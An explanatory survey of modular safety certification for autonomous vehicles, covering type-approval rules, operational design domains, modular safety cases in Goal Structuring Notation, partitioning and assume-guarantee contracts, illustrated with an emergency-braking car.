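# Modular safety certification of autonomous systems in changing environments

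## Certification in parts and the problem of a changing environment

Certification is a formal judgement, by an authority or an independent assessor, that a system meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. In modular certification, assessors examine parts of the system separately, and someone then argues that the assembled system is safe. Autonomous systems such as driverless cars, drones and mobile robots are hard to certify this way because some of their parts learned their behaviour from data and because their surroundings keep changing after approval. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 participants and describes the assurance of such systems as unresolved. The causes it lists include physical environments that engineers cannot predict and "black-box" components, whose inner workings give an assessor little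 evidence.

### What a certificate asserts and who issues it

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an approval authority grants whole-vehicle type-approval to certify that a type of vehicle satisfies the relevant administrative provisions and technical requirements. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car, certifying that it matches the approved type and complied with the rules in force when it left the factory. Neither the approval nor the certificate covers later changes in the traffic the car will encounter.

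The same law already lets an authority certify some parts on their own, because its definition of type-approval covers a type of "vehicle, system, component or separate technical unit" (European Union, 2024, consolidated text).

For driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) adds rules for the automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do the driving. As first adopted, it covered only three uses: travel within a predefined area, trips along a predefined route between two hubs, and automated parking. It also legally defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable when it exceeds that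 of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the ODD, so the safety threshold is defined only for those conditions.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has run a compliance testing programme since 1968 but issues no approval certificates. By the definition above, self-certification is not certification, because it is a declaration by an interested party. The manufacturer still needs a sound engineering argument to support that declaration.

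### A car with automatic emergency braking

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic emergency braking, which stops a car from running into the vehicle ahead and is simple enough to follow through the whole certification process. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the crash-testing institute IIHS, 20 manufacturers now fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. The technology is still unfinished, though. A stricter American rule requires the system to intervene at up to 90 mph and perform better in the dark. In November 2026, the regulator proposed moving the rule's deadline from 2029 to 2031 because the technology had progressed less than expected, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

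Three sensors in the example measure the distance to the vehicle ahead.

- The radar's maker guarantees a maximum error, provided that the vehicle ahead has at least a certain width.
- The laser sensor's maker gives a similar guarantee for air free of rain, snow and other particles.
- The third sensor is a camera with a neural network that estimates distance from the image. Its designers expect it to work well in practice, but nobody guarantees anything about it.

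A small program takes the median of the three readings and passes it to a controller. When the distance falls below a danger threshold, which depends on the car's speed, the controller triggers full braking, and the brakes slow the car by a known amount.

Vin and colleagues attribute only the radar and the laser sensor to outside manufacturers. Suppose, as a harder case, that five different firms supply the radar, the laser sensor, the camera network, the controller and the brakes. The carmaker is then the integrator, the organisation that assembles the suppliers' components and is accountable for the safety of the whole car. Suppose also that the car's ODD covers public roads by day and night, in dry weather or rain, at up to 120 km/h, but excludes snowfall.

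Each of the five supplied parts is a component, meaning a piece of the system with defined inputs and outputs. The camera network is a learned component, because its behaviour comes from training on data. A module is any part of the system, or of the argument for its safety, that someone assesses separately. Modules need not match components. For example, an assessor might treat all three sensors and the median program as one module, and a claim about how often it rains on the car's routes as another.

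### How a safety case links claims to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It supports a main claim with narrower ones. In a hypothetical example from Vin and colleagues, a regulator requires a car to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead in at least a set percentage of cases, with a set level of statistical confidence. Three narrower claims support the claim that the car meets this requirement: the distance estimate is accurate to within a stated error; given an accurate estimate, the controller orders full braking in time; and given that order, the car loses enough speed.

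Each narrower claim needs suitable evidence. A mathematical proof may establish the claim about the controller, whose logic does not depend on the weather. Measurements on a test track can support the claim about the brakes. The claim about the accuracy of the distance estimate is the hardest to support, since accuracy depends on everything the sensors may encounter, and much of the evidence will have to come from simulation and road tests. The safety case must also include an argument that the three claims together imply the top-level claim, because test reports on the parts do not by themselves establish that claim about the car.

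The environment enters at the top of the safety argument and affects every level below. According to *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), a developer has to justify that a function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context. Developers usually describe that context in an ODD specification. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites two standards for this task, the British taxonomy PAS 1883 (2020) and the international specification ISO 34503 (2023).

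International rules are moving towards this form of justification. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to a meeting record at GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. One of them, draft UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

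### Why industry wants certification in parts

The clearest reason to certify a system in parts is that its parts get updated. If a carmaker tests an emergency-braking system only as a whole, any change to any part invalidates the earlier tests. Vin and colleagues argue that if the carmaker analyzes each component separately, only the components that changed need new tests or proofs. This matters most for learned components, which firms retrain often as new data arrive.

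A radar firm that sells one unit to several carmakers would like a single assessment to serve them all. *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Mobility*, by Deshmukh, Könighofer and colleagues, records similar wishes at a February 2024 seminar of academic and industrial engineers. One working group wanted a framework for reusing specifications, past arguments with their evidence, test scenarios and raw data. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed criticised developing a system for every foreseeable condition before release, which delays deployment and prevents engineers from learning from operation. Castillo-Effen proposed instead to target a limited set of conditions, reuse assurance material and widen the operating domain gradually. This approach is related to dynamic certification, in which the permitted uses and contexts change as evidence accumulates.

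Firms may also want to keep their designs confidential. The camera firm might refuse to show a carmaker its training data or the inside of its neural network. Under separate assessment, an independent assessor could examine both, and the carmaker would receive only a contract stating what the camera guarantees and under which assumptions. This would work only if the assessor knew how to examine a neural network. Assessors are least equipped to judge the part that would gain most from separate assessment, because there is no standard procedure for certifying the safety of AI-based systems, as Christof Budnik of Siemens pointed out at the same seminar.

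### Four kinds of change after deployment

Evidence about a system is specific to the context in which it was collected. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes changes to the system, such as a software update, from changes to its environment, such as a move to another city. Environmental changes need to be divided further into three kinds, because engineers would detect and respond to each differently.

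The mildest change is in the mix of conditions within the ODD. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that drives in the same city through autumn and winter and then through spring and summer. The car and road network stay the same, but the frequency of rain, darkness and glare changes. In their illustrative figures, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the total in the colder half of the year and 9% in the warmer half. The chance of failure in a randomly drawn scenario depends on these frequencies, which a list of permitted conditions would not capture, so the researchers represent an operating domain as a probability distribution over scenarios.

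Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data or conditions used to develop or test a component and those it meets in use. Seasonal change is one example, and it shows that a shift can occur even when every condition is still on the permitted list. If the emergency-braking car passed its tests in a dry summer, the laser sensor's guarantee will apply for fewer hours in a wet winter, and the failure rate from the summer tests may well be too optimistic.

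Snowfall takes the same car out of its ODD. Evidence from inside the domain then no longer supports the safety claim, and the car needs a prepared response. The European Commission's regulation provides for a "control strategy" in such cases, which may include a lower maximum speed, a manoeuvre to a safe stop, or remote intervention. Participants in the 2024 seminar considered stopping insufficient on freeways. They also discussed robots that deliver blood samples in a Japanese hospital. The hospital is in an earthquake zone, so a robot that halts in a corridor could block an evacuation.

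Changes in the world that make the ODD description out of date are harder to notice. If electric scooters become common on the roads where the emergency-braking car drives, the road type, weather and speed limit will still match the description, so a check of those items would find nothing wrong. But the camera network's training data may not have included scooters, and a scooter may be too narrow for the radar's guarantee to cover. Drafters of guidance for the UN rules have encountered this problem. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from an engineering group at the University of Warwick, would extend the words "no new behaviours or traffic flows" in the safety-case guidance to cover traffic density and new types of moving road user. It would also mention traffic behaviour separately, because the ODD does not define it.

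Finally, the system itself changes. Brake pads wear until full braking no longer slows the car as much as the brake firm guaranteed. The camera firm retrains its network and sends out an update. A network that learns in service changes even without an update. Of these changes, updates are the easiest for an authority to track, because the European regulation provides for an identification number that represents the software relevant to the approval, but brake wear does not change that number.

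### Assumptions that no module controls

These changes are especially a problem for modular certification because the evidence for each module depends on assumptions about an environment that no single firm controls. The laser firm can test its sensor in clear air, but it has no control over whether the air stays clear in use, just as the radar firm has no control over who rides a motorcycle.

The median program's distance estimate is certain to be accurate only if at least two of its three readings are. Since nobody guarantees the camera, both the radar and the laser sensor have to be within their stated conditions. Rain alone removes the guarantee on the estimate, and so does a motorcycle on a dry day, even though the car is still inside its ODD and every supplier's evidence is as good as before. The estimate may well remain accurate, but the carmaker has to show this by testing. To know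 how much testing it needs, it has to know how often rain and narrow vehicles occur on the roads in question, which neither sensor firm has any reason to have measured.

Each component's environment includes the rest of the car. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a single update can invalidate assumptions that several components share. Suppose the controller firm releases software that brakes slightly later. The car then comes closer to the vehicle ahead before it slows, so the camera has to judge more close-range images than it did in its tests, and the brakes have less distance to stop the car. Because the camera and the brakes haven't themselves changed, a rule that requires new tests only for changed components would miss both effects unless somebody had written down the relevant assumptions.

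Collecting each supplier's worst case does not solve the problem either. A working group at the 2024 seminar considered this approach and realised that the worst cases might be incompatible. A laser sensor's might be a blizzard and a camera's might be low sun in a clear sky, which cannot occur together. A moderately wet road and a moderately late braking order may also each be tolerable alone but dangerous together. Deshmukh and colleagues record the group's conclusion that engineers should analyse the components' worst behaviour in combination. This requires part of the whole-system analysis that firms hoped to avoid by certifying in parts, and the integrator who has to do it may never have seen the camera's training data.

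## Dividing a safety case into modules

Aircraft makers faced a similar problem when they began to run several functions on one computer. Until then, an autopilot and a flight management system each had its own computer. Rushby (2001) explains in *Modular Certification* that the separate computers stopped faults from spreading and let engineers argue for the safety of each function more or less independently. But the separate computers also duplicated hardware and limited what the functions could do together. In the newer design, integrated modular avionics, programs for different functions share processors, memory and data lines.

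Kelly (2001) observed in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* that a safety case traditionally covered one fixed system, but an aircraft with shared computers can change its configuration many times during its life. Justifying every possible configuration in advance costs too much for all but small systems, and writing a new safety case after each change loses the flexibility that motivated the design. Kelly proposed dividing the safety case into modules that follow the structure of the system as far as possible, so that engineers could replace one part of the argument along with the matching part of the aircraft. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, writing for a working group of British avionics firms, later reported using these techniques in a substantial industrial case study.

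### What each module shows and hides

Kelly drew the arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for safety cases. A box called a goal holds a claim, such as "the controller orders full braking in time". Lines lead from it to narrower goals and finally to "solutions", which are references to evidence. Other symbols attach context, which includes definitions, assumptions and the conditions under which a claim holds. The Safety-Critical Systems Club now maintains the notation, and its *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines the third version.

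A module is a section of such a diagram with a published interface. Kelly's interface has seven entries:

1. the claims that the module supports and offers to others
2. the evidence it contains
3. the context it defines
4. the claims it leaves for some other module, not yet chosen, to support
5. the claims it borrows from particular named modules
6. the evidence it borrows from them
7. the context it borrows from them

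A borrowed claim appears in the diagram as an "away goal", a box that repeats the claim and names the module that contains the supporting argument. The engineers who write the controller's module can use the claim "the distance estimate is accurate" without repeating the argument for it, and readers know where to find that argument.

Kelly lets authors hide the reasoning between a module's published claims and its evidence, but wants all context and evidence on the interface, including items that matter only deep inside the argument, because undeclared assumptions make reuse dangerous. Kelly's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996 after engineers had reused software from an earlier rocket.

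This requirement is hard to reconcile with suppliers' wish for secrecy. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a module may now have several interfaces with different scopes for different partners, and one purpose of interfaces is to protect intellectual property. The camera firm could therefore give the carmaker a shorter list than it gives an assessor. But the shorter list still has to include every condition that could conflict with the rest of the car. The firm can keep its images secret, but for safety it has to tell the carmaker that none of them shows a scooter.

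### From one hazard to several modules

For the emergency-braking car, the work starts with the whole vehicle, because a hazard is something the vehicle does. Here, the car hits the vehicle ahead because it brakes too late or too weakly. The integrator turns this hazard into the minimum-distance claim at the top of the safety case. The three narrower claims, about the distance estimate, the controller and the brakes, each get a module. The integrator also needs modules for matters that belong to no single supplier. One possible division is this:

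| Module | Claim it publishes | Context and evidence it shows | What it borrows | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate | The estimate is within a stated error | Minimum width of the vehicle ahead, clear air for the laser sensor, road tests | Frequency of rain and narrow vehicles, protected computing time | Sensor design, internals of the network |
| Controller | Full braking starts in time | Danger threshold, proof of the braking logic | Accuracy of the estimate, protected computing time | Program code |
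| Brakes | The car slows by a stated amount | Road grip, limit on pad wear, track tests | Nothing | Materials and manufacture |
| Road conditions | Rain and narrow vehicles are no more frequent than stated | Region, season, traffic counts | Nothing | Raw recordings |
| Shared computer | No program can take another's memory or computing time | Processor type and settings, test results | Nothing | Internals of the operating system |
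| Interactions | The parts remain safe in combination | Distances and speeds covered by the tests, whole-car tests | The claims of all the other modules | Intermediate reasoning |

In Kelly's method, engineers join two modules in three steps, first matching the claims that one module leaves open with those that another publishes. The claims don't match if, for example, the controller's proof holds only for errors of up to one metre and the sensors' module guarantees only that errors stay within two metres.

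Next they check that the context and evidence of the two modules agree. Kelly gives a simple example of a mismatch, in which one module assumes 10–20°C and another 20–30°C. In the braking car, the check fails because the laser sensor's context is rain-free air and the car's ODD includes rain. The notation helps expose this conflict early but doesn't resolve it. The carmaker has to either exclude rain from the ODD or produce evidence that the estimate stays accurate in rain.

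Finally, engineers confirm that every away goal points to a claim that exists. They then record the claims they matched and the context they judged consistent. Kelly calls this record a contract between argument modules. It is separate from a component's contract, which describes how the component behaves.

Kelly concedes that the consistency check is much easier to state than to carry out. Two safety analyses may describe the same failure differently, or the evidence in one module may be based on the assumption that two parts are independent when another module's model of the system shows a connection between them.

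Dividing the case saves work when something changes, so Kelly recommends testing the division against likely changes before adopting it. If the controller firm rewrites its software and the new version still meets the recorded claims, only the controller's module needs revision. In Kelly's avionics example, a change to one application leaves the other 13 modules unchanged if the application's interface stays the same. If the new controller software brakes later, letting the car come closer to the vehicle ahead, the interactions module needs revision too, and possibly the modules for the sensors and brakes. A change to how the computer manages memory can create new ways for any program to disturb any other, so most of the case may need to be re-examined.

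Whether engineers can replace a component without breaking the safety argument depends partly on how they word the claims. Kelly advises them to require outcomes from other modules rather than mechanisms, and to require the minimum acceptable rather than what they would like. If the controller's module requires a particular laser sensor, any replacement breaks the argument. Requiring "an error below one metre" instead lets engineers later replace the laser sensor with a better radar.

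### What the shared computer must guarantee

Separate arguments are sound only if the parts can't interfere with each other in ways the arguments leave out. Suppose the camera network and the controller run on the same processor. The network might take longer to process a crowded street, which would delay the braking command even though the controller's logic is correct.

Partitioning uses hardware and software mechanisms to keep a faulty program from interfering with the memory, computing time and communications of other programs. For example, a memory management unit can block a program from writing into another's memory, and a scheduler can stop it from overrunning its allotted time. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) describes partitioning as a way to restore the fault containment that integrated systems would otherwise lack. Rushby pointed out in 2001 that these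 mechanisms have to lie outside the programs, because nobody can count on a failed program to respect its limits.

The programs cannot be completely isolated because they have to exchange data. Di Vito (1999), in *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics*, therefore offers a formal model for showing that cooperating programs do not also interfere unintentionally. Unintended interference can also travel through an intended connection, as when a failed processor floods a shared data line with messages and disturbs other processors. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, take this case from a European railway standard. Their design puts the argument against unintended interference in one module, which engineers ideally write only once. Arguments about intended exchanges depend on which programs are installed,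 so engineers revise them for each configuration.

An interface between two programs is horizontal, and one between a program and the computing platform it runs on is vertical. The braking controller might require its platform to provide protected memory, a minimum share of computing time and delivery of sensor data within a few milliseconds. The platform's maker guarantees these services for stated processors and settings. Under Kelly's advice, the controller's module should cite the property "protected memory" but not the chip maker's method of achieving it. The carmaker can then change chip suppliers without reopening the controller's argument, as long as the new platform offers the same guarantees.

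Even with partitioning, a faulty component can deliver wrong data or do its own job badly. Certification has to cover such failures, so Rushby wants each component to have reduced guarantees for abnormal conditions in addition to its normal guarantees. For instance, an aircraft's thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller, but it must behave safely if the data stop.

Rushby ranks these guarantees by level, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse conditions. If a component has internal faults of severity *i* and every component it interacts with delivers a guarantee of level *i* or better, it must also deliver level *i* or better. This rule prevents one failure from leading to a worse one. For example, a design would violate the rule if the controller responded to a camera failure by braking so hard that the car's nose dipped and the laser sensor lost sight of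 the vehicle ahead.

### Assessing risk one module at a time

Engineers at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, have extended modularity from the safety argument to the risk assessment behind it. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes how they first tried to build a single safety case for an autonomous ferry. This proved impractical because the argument needed too many nodes and dependencies, and the firms that shared responsibility did not necessarily want to show each other their details.

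They then used a description of how the ferry works to write a contract for each component, stating what it guarantees and what it assumes. The ferry as a whole guarantees a safe minimum distance from obstacles. One component supplies data about obstacles and the ferry itself, a motion planner chooses the next position, and a positioning system moves the ferry there. The planner assumes that it receives data on all obstacles and that somebody has entered a valid route. The organisation that deploys the ferry guarantees the route, so the contracts cover people's duties as well as equipment.

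Analysts can check each contract by asking whether its guarantee could fail even if every assumption were true. They can check each link between contracts by asking whether the supporting guarantee could be true while the assumption that rests on it is false. For example, the obstacle component might report accurately on everything it detects and still miss a kayak. Its guarantee, read narrowly, would hold, but the planner's assumption that it has data on all obstacles would be false. Each guarantee and each link has its own argument module, so analysts can begin where the uncertainty is greatest. On the ferry, they began with autonomous navigation and set aside the internal details of the positioning system, which had a proven record.

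The driving example concerns robotaxis that obstructed emergency services. A robotaxi can be safe for its passengers and nearby road users and still block a fire engine. An analysis of the car alone could easily miss this harm, because the harm arises in the city's emergency response. McGeorge and Glomsrud propose that analysts also work at the level of the city and set a constraint that the robotaxi must guarantee to respect, such as staying out of emergency lanes.

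Their evidence is experience from one ferry project, and they do not measure whether assessors find as many hazards this way as they would by analysing the system as a whole. They say the approach also requires a model of which part controls what, except perhaps for simple, well-understood components, because failures that emerge from interaction would otherwise be very hard to find.

### Whether safety can be divided

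Many safety engineers would object that safety belongs to a system as a whole, not to its parts. Rushby (2002), in the seminar slides *Modular Certification*, describes safety as emergent in this sense and notes that the smallest thing an authority certifies in civil air transport is a complete airplane or engine.

Rushby's 2001 report uses Concorde's tyres to illustrate the problem. Engineers can specify a tyre's strength, its ability to shed water and the heat it gives off after take-off, which all concern known interfaces between the tyre and the aircraft or runway. But a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. No conventional interface includes this danger, and the same tyre might not pose it on another aircraft. Rushby found the argument compelling and concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible.

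Hazards can also arise when no part has failed. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, mention a car with separate systems for speed control and stability control. Engineers who study each system's contract on its own may overlook how the systems interact on a slippery road.

Kelly replies that nobody should expect the modules for individual parts to add up to a complete argument. Combined effects need modules of their own. Bate and Kelly agree that safety is a property of the whole system and warn against confusing modular reasoning with modular behaviour. In principle this answers the objection, since engineers still analyse the whole system and use modules to organise the results.

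An interactions module can contain only the interactions somebody has thought of. An engineer who never imagined a tyre piercing a fuel tank would not have written a module about it. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of components. Five components form 10 pairs and 26 combinations of two or more, while ten form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations.

Partitioning rules out many of the ways one software module can disrupt another. Rushby's proposal depends on it and covers only programs that share computing resources, assessed within a given aircraft. Nothing equivalent separates a car's sensors from their shared physical surroundings, so spray from a lorry can reach the camera and the laser sensor at the same moment. The method is therefore likely to help less with an autonomous car than with avionics software, because so much of the car's risk comes through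 its sensors. The carmaker can expect to save work on later updates, but the first analysis of the whole car remains about as hard as before.

### Evidence that applies to only one system

Even when a component's argument is reusable, much of its evidence may not be. Graydon and Bate show this with a program that estimates the fuel level in heavy road vehicles. A driver who trusts a wrong estimate may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles become hard to control without engine power. Yet the program looks harmless in isolation because it has neither mass nor energy.

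Safety depends on the compiled program running on a particular processor. If a firm moves the same source code to a new microcontroller, it has to repeat the functional tests, because a compiler fault or a wrong setting could change the program's behaviour. Memory use also varies, since an ordinary integer may take 16 bits on one platform and 32 on another. In one of Graydon and Bate's sample contracts, a task takes at most one millisecond, but only when it is compiled with a named compiler without optimisation and runs without interruption on a named processor at about 200 MHz with its caches off. Graydon and Bate would use such a figure to choose between components but not to certify a finished system.

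One proposal is to give each component two argument modules. A certified module contains the claims that hold in every system, such as the claim that the test plan covers the requirements. An assessor checks this module once. A pattern module contains the full argument, with gaps where each customer inserts its own test results. If a carmaker moved its camera network to a faster chip, it could keep the test plan and the structure of the argument but would have to run the tests again.

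A second difficulty, which has no such remedy, is that neither formal analysis nor careful listing can guarantee that engineers have found every assumption. A customer who has satisfied every stated assumption therefore still has to analyse safety in the new system, especially if the supplier developed the component without knowing where it would be used.

### Driving systems with no internal boundaries

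Everything so far assumes that the system has separate parts. Some newer driving systems use one neural network to turn camera images directly into driving actions. If such a network replaced the sensors' software and the controller in the braking car, there would be no separate distance estimate to check or to cite in the controller's argument. Partitioning could still protect the network from other programs, but it would not create boundaries inside the network.

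*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in images and instructions in ordinary language and produce driving actions with explanations in words. Accepting such instructions adds a new hazard, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it.

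Yu and colleagues built a safety case for one such system, SimLingo, and divided the argument by what the system has to do. Their hazard analysis lists five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as being at an intersection, overtaking and reversing. They worked out what a dangerous instruction could lead to in these situations. They also extended the usual analysis to cover what should happen when an instruction is safe, since a car that refused every instruction might never reach its destination. From the results, they developed two reusable argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting adequate ones. Each template breaks its main claim down by driving situation.

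This divides the argument into modules that don't correspond to parts of the network. A new camera in the original braking car mainly affects one module, but retraining SimLingo could change its behavior both at intersections and when reversing. The developers would have to renew the evidence for every claim, so almost any update would count as the most disruptive kind in Kelly's scheme. The situations also overlap. A car may speed up while overtaking near an intersection, and good results for each situation alone do not establish that the combination is safe. The top claim is also narrow, because it concerns SimLingo in CARLA, a driving simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly.

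A carmaker that wants perception it can assess separately would have to design it into the car, for example by keeping a conventional emergency-braking system with its own sensors alongside the network. That system could have a modular safety case like the one in the table. The interactions module would then also have to show that the car stays safe when the network commands acceleration while the emergency system commands braking.

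## Contracts between components

A claim such as "the distance estimate is accurate" is useful to the controller's engineers only if they know when it holds. A component's contract tells them by pairing the component's assumptions (A) with its guarantees (G). *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) describes such contracts as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between a manufacturer and its suppliers. An integrator can also use them to calculate, before any hardware exists, what the assembled system would guarantee and which assumptions it would still depend on.

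### Contracts as sets of behaviours

The calculation starts from behaviours. A behaviour is one history of the system, with a value for every variable at every moment. For the braking car, it might be a ten-second record of the speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the sensor readings, the braking command and the grip of the road.

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines the assumption A and the guarantee G as sets of behaviours. For example, the assumption "the road is dry" is the set of all behaviours in which the road is dry. A component is the set of behaviours it can display. Connecting two components means taking the intersection of their sets, because the combined system can only do what both allow.

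An environment satisfies a contract if all its behaviours lie in A. A component M implements the contract if it delivers G in every such environment, that is, if M ∩ A ⊆ G. The contract requires nothing of the component outside A, so a laser sensor whose contract assumes rain-free air can give wrong readings in rain and still implement its contract.

Two contracts can be worded differently but require the same thing. "The error is below one metre" and "the error is below one metre, or it is raining" are equivalent guarantees when the contract assumes no rain. To get a single version, engineers put the contract in saturated form by adding every behaviour outside the assumption A (written ¬A) to the guarantee G, which becomes G ∪ ¬A. According to *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), saturation does not change which components implement a contract or which environments satisfy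 it.

A contract is compatible if some environment satisfies it and consistent if some component implements it. For saturated contracts this means only that A and G are not empty, which is a weak test. For example, a contract that assumes a dry road and guarantees that the car stops in zero metres is consistent, because its saturated guarantee still contains every behaviour on a wet road. *Assume-Guarantee (A/G) Contracts* adds a stricter condition, feasibility, which requires at least one behaviour in both A and G and so rules out this contract.

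### When one component can replace another

Refinement makes it safe to replace one component with another. For saturated contracts, (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) if A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂, so the first contract assumes no more and guarantees no less than the second. Every component that implements the first contract therefore also implements the second.

Suppose the car's current radar guarantees an error of at most one metre if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.5 metres wide. A new radar guarantees the same, and also an error of at most two metres for anything wider than half a metre, which includes most motorcycles. The new contract refines the old one. Without saturation, the comparison would not show this, because the new contract permits a two-metre error behind a motorcycle and the old guarantee, read without its width assumption, does not. In saturated form, the old guarantee permits any error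 behind a motorcycle, because a motorcycle is less than 1.5 metres wide.

An improved component does not always come with a contract that refines the old one. Suppose the camera firm retrains its network and halves the error, but the new version needs brighter light. The new contract has a stronger guarantee but a narrower assumption, so the carmaker can't swap in the new version without checking whether anything in the car relied on the camera at dusk.

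The integrator also writes a contract for the whole car, combines the suppliers' contracts and checks that the combination refines the car's contract. If it does, the suppliers can work independently, because any set of components that implement their contracts will together satisfy the car's. A supplier can later replace its contract with a refinement of it, and the combination will still refine the car's contract.

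### How composition discharges assumptions

Combining contracts is called composition. For two saturated contracts, the combined contract has

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee is that both components deliver their own guarantees. The combined assumption can be weaker than A₁ ∩ A₂, because components often provide what their neighbours need, so the surroundings don't have to provide everything either component needs.

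The braking car could have two contracts at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Perception, meaning the three sensors and the median program, assumes clear air and a vehicle of ordinary width. It guarantees to report a stationary vehicle from at least 50 metres away. Braking, meaning the controller and the brakes, assumes that the road is dry and that the report arrives while the car is at least 35 metres from the vehicle. It guarantees that the car stops in time.

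A history in clear air in which the report arrives at only 20 metres breaks braking's assumption, so A₁ ∩ A₂ excludes it, which would require the surroundings to prevent it. But the history also breaks perception's guarantee, so it lies in ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), and the formula adds it back to A. This is harmless because a perception system that implements its contract never produces such a history. The surroundings then only have to provide clear air, a wide enough vehicle and a dry road. The assumption about the report is "discharged", or removed, because perception guarantees it.

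The surroundings of the whole system, together with one component, must satisfy the other component's assumptions. The formula follows from this principle, which Incer and colleagues trace to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. In the slides *Contract Theories* by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), A is therefore the largest set for which A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂. The first condition allows every behaviour in A₁ ∪ ¬G₂, and the second every behaviour in A₂ ∪ ¬G₁. For saturated contracts, the intersection of these two sets is exactly the formula above. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) shows that the formula has the same form for five suppliers, with all five assumptions and all five guarantees.

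Composing contracts repeatedly soon produces formulas too long to read. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that shortens them by rewriting them in terms of only the assembled system's inputs and outputs. The shortened contract may assume more or guarantee less than the exact one, but any system that satisfies the exact contract also satisfies the shortened one.

### The same car on a wet road

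The 35 metres in the braking contract come from a short calculation. If the car travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and then slows at a constant rate a, it stops after

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while they do. It stops in 35 metres, well within the 50 metres that perception guarantees. (At 120 km/h, the top of the car's ODD, it would need about 86 metres even on a dry road, so these contracts support a claim only for lower speeds.)

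Suppose a shower has just ended. The air is clear, but the road is still wet, and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 50 metres, and the stopping distance rises to 60. Perception reports the stationary vehicle at 50 metres, as guaranteed, but the car hits it at about 9 m/s (32 km/h).

No component has broken its contract. The perception component met its guarantee, and the braking component's guarantee did not apply because its contract assumed the grip of a dry road. The carmaker's claim that the car stops in time on every road in its operational design domain (ODD) is false, because the ODD includes wet roads.

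The carmaker could have found this error on paper. The combined contract still assumes a dry road, but the car's own contract has to hold on wet roads too. The refinement check fails because the combined contract assumes more than the car's contract allows.

### Guarantees for every context and for some

A brake firm that sells to many carmakers could avoid the problem by guaranteeing only 4 m/s² everywhere, but it would understate how well its brakes perform on dry roads. Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues separate strong contracts from weak ones in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*. A strong contract holds in every context where a customer may use the component, and its assumptions are compulsory. A weak contract adds guarantees for particular contexts. It applies only when its own assumptions and all the strong contracts hold, and a customer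 whose context doesn't match can ignore it.

The brake firm's strong contract could assume that the pads are within their wear limit and guarantee braking of at least 4 m/s² on any road in the ODD. A weak contract could also guarantee 8 m/s² on dry roads. For wet roads, the carmaker can then rely only on the strong guarantee, under which the car needs 60 metres to stop but has a detection range of only 50 metres. The carmaker must therefore extend the detection range or lower the speed. The car can use the weak guarantee while driving only if it can detect whether the road is dry.

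Sljivo and colleagues apply the distinction to an aircraft's wheel brakes, which must turn a pedal signal into a braking command within 10 milliseconds. Their first contract for this time limit is weak because it depends on a particular processor and compiler. It also assumes that the control unit and the hydraulics each take at most 4 milliseconds, and the link between them at most 0.1 milliseconds.

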